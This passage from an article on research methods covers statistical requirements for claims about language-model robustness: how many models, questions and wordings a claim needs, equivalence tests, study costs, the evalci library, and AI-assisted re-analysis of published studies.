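This gives at least five models, but they are not all independent, because the last is a modified copy of another. The generative models also tend to make the same mistakes. In a dataset of politicians' tweets, of the tweets mislabelled by at least one of two generative models, an average of 52% were mislabelled by both. If their errors were unrelated, the figure would have been about 13%. The overlap between the generative models and RoBERTa was only 24%, so adding a different kind of model provides more information than adding another similar one.

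The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has also published guidance for independent evaluators. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends diverse test questions, power analysis, and checking automatic marking against human judgement on a representative sample. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity and reproducibility. However, external validity here means that results carry over from the test to real use, not from one model to another.

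In January 2026, the US agency NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices. A separate NIST statistical report used mixed-effects models to estimate the accuracy of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and its estimates included the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

| Proposal | Models | Datasets and wordings | Analysis |
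|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | No minimum | No minimum | Error bars or tests, with their source of variation |
| ACL Rolling Review | No minimum | Number of examples reported | Error bars, and whether a score is a single run, average or maximum |
| Evertz and colleagues | A diverse, representative set, or a narrower claim | Prompt format reported | Manual check of labels produced by AI |
| Timoneda and Vallejo Vera | At least five | Expert-labelled data, standard prompt, variants summarised | Repeated runs, with margins for replication fixed in advance |
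| International Network | Depends on the purpose | Diverse questions | Power analysis, and automatic marking checked by people |

### Checking a leaderboard with evalci

The free Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) can make the recommended analysis easier. It takes a table with one row per question and model, and calculates confidence intervals, paired tests, clustered intervals, corrections for multiple comparisons and power. The methods are decades old, and the contribution is to put them in one package that reads the output of common testing software. A robustness researcher could use it to compare original and altered wordings by entering them as if they were two models.

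As a demonstration, Chandrahas re-analysed nine models' scores on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions, using a table published with Llama 3. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 possible pairs. These gaps were 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points, each with a corrected p-value of 0.065.

This is weak evidence that the three rankings are due to chance. The published accuracies imply uncorrected p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03, so all three gaps would be significant without a correction. They would also be significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which the library offers as an alternative.

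The test was also unpaired, because the table gives only overall scores. Chandrahas points out that a paired test would probably be more powerful. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-4o. If exactly one of the two models was right on 8% of the questions, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.0008, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 36 comparisons. The re-analysis therefore gives more reason to publish results for each question than to distrust that leaderboard.

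The library covers the questions in a study but not the models. A general claim requires an estimate of how much an effect varies between models, and the library has no function for computing one.

### Requirements for three strengths of claim

The table lists what a claim of each strength should require. The last column shows whether each requirement comes from a published proposal, a calculation or judgement.

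| Requirement | The effect exists in one model | Most current models have it | Language models as such have it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One dated snapshot | Five from unrelated families if all show the effect, or eight if one does not | The same, across a wide range of sizes and release dates | Variety is published, numbers are calculated |
| Questions | Enough for 80% power | Enough in each model | Enough in each model | Published and calculated |
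| Datasets | One | Two, built independently | Two or more | Judgement |
| Wordings | Those named in the claim | About five per condition | About five per condition | Principle is published, number is judgement |
| Repeat | Same model, new questions | Second dataset can serve | Second dataset can serve | Calculated |
| Variation between models | Not needed | Estimate and prediction interval | Estimate and prediction interval | Calculated |
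| Mechanism | Not needed | Not needed | One that has survived a test | Published argument |

For a claim about one model, the replication should use new questions, because the rude-prompt effect was stable over ten runs but disappeared on other questions. New questions also give an estimate of the effect that is free of any exaggeration caused by selecting significant results.

To claim that most models show an effect, a researcher needs to test at least five and find it in all of them. If only half of all models had the effect, five drawn at random would all show it about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), while four would all show it 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. If one model fails to show the effect, the researcher needs eight, because seven or more of the eight would show it by chance 3.5% of the time. The models should come from different families, because related models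 provide less independent evidence.

A general claim should not require a significant result in every model, because estimating the average effect and its variation between models uses the same data better. If the effect is real in all five models and the study has 80% power in each, the chance that all five results are significant is only about 33% (0.8⁵). Raising that chance to 80% would require about 96% power in each model, and so roughly 1.7 times as many questions. The four-point drop that needed about 480 questions would then need about 830.

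Two datasets are enough to show that an effect depends on one of them, but not to estimate how much it varies across datasets. The two have to be independent. GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic would count as one dataset, because GSM-Symbolic consists of rewritten GSM8K problems.

Agreement among models cannot replace a check on the scoring. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used ten combinations of generative model and prompt to label uncivil tweets by US legislators, then compared the two parties. The human labels showed one party's tweets to be more uncivil, but all ten combinations pointed to the other party, and eight of the ten results were statistically significant. A rule requiring only that models agree would have led to the wrong conclusion. RoBERTa, which the researchers had trained on human labels, gave an estimate close to that from the human labels.

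A proposed mechanism has been tested only if it led to a prediction that could have failed. The explanation for why repeating a prompt helps passed one such test, because padding the prompt to the same length did not help. The explanation depends on models processing text in order, so it also predicts little or no gain in a model such as RoBERTa, which processes text in both directions at once. Testing that prediction would be more informative than adding another model that processes text in order.

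### Fixing the plan and releasing the data

Researchers should write down their plan before they see any results. The plan should name the models, datasets and main comparison, and justify the number of questions with a power calculation. It should also fix the scoring rule, the criteria for excluding answers and the set of comparisons that a multiple-testing correction will cover. Researchers should compute confidence intervals from differences paired by question, and cluster by template if questions share one.

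A fixed plan still allows preliminary work. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) tried out their method on ten published studies, registered their plan, and then applied the method to 180 studies, including those ten. Leaving out the ten changed their main result only from 80% to 79%. The International Network recommends logging each later change to the procedure, the reason for it, and its effect on the results.

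After the study, researchers should release every answer with its question, prompt and score. Other researchers can then apply a different scoring rule or run a paired test without paying for new answers. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also ask for the full prompt, the number of runs, the date of access and a summary of the prompt variants tried. The summary is particularly useful because readers otherwise can't tell how many wordings the researchers tried before the published one.

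Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that if a model's name ends in "latest", the company updates it without notice. They prefer open models, because a researcher can save an exact copy.

### Showing that there is no effect

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that a perturbation is harmless, since a non-significant result is not enough. They first choose a margin, the smallest change they would care about. They then run two tests, one of whether the effect is above the lower limit and one of whether it is below the upper limit. If both succeed at the 5% level, the effect is small enough to ignore. In practice, researchers check that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

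Suppose rewording changes the result on 10% of questions, half in each direction, so the true effect on accuracy is zero. The number of questions needed for 80% power is approximately

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × variance of the changes / margin²

Establishing equivalence within a margin of two points requires 8.56 × 0.10 / 0.02², or about 2,140 questions. A margin of four points requires about 535. With 500 questions, the 90% interval extends about 2.3 points on either side of the estimate, so the study could not establish equivalence within two points even if it measured a difference of zero.

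The later test of GPT-4o on 570 questions found that very rude prompts scored 0.2 points higher than very polite ones. If a tenth of the results changed between the two tones, the 90% interval would run from about −2.0 to 2.4 points. This would exclude the four-point gain in the original study, but not a gain of two points.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also set the margins for a replication in advance, but they suggest basing them on the variation between the original runs, for instance two standard deviations either side of the average. This can be far too strict for a stable model. Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 in three runs of one labelling task, on a scale from 0 to 1. A replication would have to score between about 0.511 and 0.515, so 0.510 would count as a failure even though the difference hardly matters. If a model's scores vary widely, the same rule would accept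 almost any result. Basing the margin on how large a difference matters in practice avoids both problems.

A claim that rewording affects neither a model's average accuracy nor its individual answers needs a separate margin for the share of answers that change.

### What a general study costs

A study of whether rudeness lowers accuracy in current models might use 500 questions from each of three datasets, two conditions (neutral and rude), five wordings of each condition and six models. With one run of each prompt per model, it would need 500 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 90,000 answers.

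Computing is cheap for open models. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report that renting a suitable processor often costs between $0.50 and $1.50 an hour. If each answer takes one second, the study needs 25 hours and costs about $13 to $38. If the models reason at length and each answer takes 20 seconds, the study costs $250 to $750.

Companies charge for commercial models by the token. If each prompt and answer together use 500 tokens, the study uses 45 million tokens, which would cost $450 at an average price of $10 per million. Long reasoning could easily multiply the cost by ten, and running every prompt five times would multiply it by five again.

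Having people check the prompts may cost more than the computing. If a study makes questions rude by putting one of ten phrases before them, someone has to check only those ten phrases. But if it paraphrases each of 1,500 questions in ten ways, someone has to check 15,000 prompts, which would take 250 hours at one a minute.

The design could also make better use of its 90,000 answers by testing more models on fewer questions each. If a tenth of results change, 1,500 questions measure the effect in each model to within 1.6 points, but six models give only a rough estimate of how the effect varies between models. If the true effects have a standard deviation of two points between models, the prediction interval for a new model would extend about 6.1 points either side of the average. If the researcher could find 12 unrelated models, testing them on half as many questions would narrow that to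 about 4.7 points without increasing the total number of answers.

AI can reduce the cost of checking published work. Holtdirk and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 re-analyse data from 180 studies in psychology, economics and political science. For each study, the model received the paper, the data and one claim, and wrote and ran its own statistical code in five separate runs. The researchers stopped any run that reached $5, so each study cost at most $25 and all 180 at most $4,500. An earlier project needed 507 human analysts and several years to re-analyse 100 studies.

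The AI produced a usable estimate for 169 studies. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of them, but its estimate was within 0.05 of the original effect size, on a standardised scale, in only 24%. On 82 studies that people had also re-analysed, the AI reached the original conclusion 95% of the time and the people did so 83% of the time.

The original studies had supported every claim tested, so a model that always answered "supported" would have agreed every time, and higher agreement does not necessarily mean better checking. The AI seems to have done more than that, since it disagreed with a fifth of the conclusions, and telling it to be sceptical or supportive made little difference to how often it matched the original effect sizes. A fairer test would include studies with known errors and count how many the AI found.

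Holtdirk and colleagues recommend the method as a first screen, not a replacement for expert judgement. They note that re-analysing old data cannot show whether a finding holds in new data. In robustness research, an AI agent could in principle collect the new data too, because this only requires sending prompts to models. Holtdirk and colleagues' study does not show how reliably an agent would do so.

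### Objections to requiring replication

One counterexample is enough to show a weakness in a model when the failure is clear. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a harmless rewording in 20 runs out of 20, we can be 95% confident that it does so at least 86% of the time, whatever other models do. But many robustness findings are small differences in average accuracy, and even for one model, researchers need to test enough questions to tell such differences from chance.

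A company or regulator may also care about only one widely used product, in which case testing five others would not help. Such a study should name the product in its title, use questions and wordings that resemble what the product's users type, and be repeated after each update. A security team that relied on the first GPT-3.5 Turbo result from Evertz and colleagues would have underestimated the next snapshot's leak rate by more than a factor of three.

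Studying one model in depth is often a better way to find mechanisms than testing many superficially, since a researcher can alter an open model's internal parts and see what changes. A claim about language models in general needs this work, but it also needs tests on other models, because a mechanism found in one model is only a hypothesis about the others. Different teams can do the two kinds of study, as long as the paper on the single model limits its claim to that model.

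The most practical objection to requiring replication is that a company may withdraw the model before anyone finishes replicating the study. Running the experiment rarely takes long, since 90,000 answers at one per second take 25 hours, but publication is much slower. At NeurIPS in 2026, reviewing began on May 29 and authors received decisions on September 24. Researchers can avoid most of this delay by testing several models in the original study and including at least one open model that others can still run years later.

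A model's withdrawal is a stronger objection to requiring a direct replication than to requiring a conceptual one, which can be run on the model's successor. A failure on the successor does not prove that the first result was wrong, but it does count against any claim that current models have the effect.
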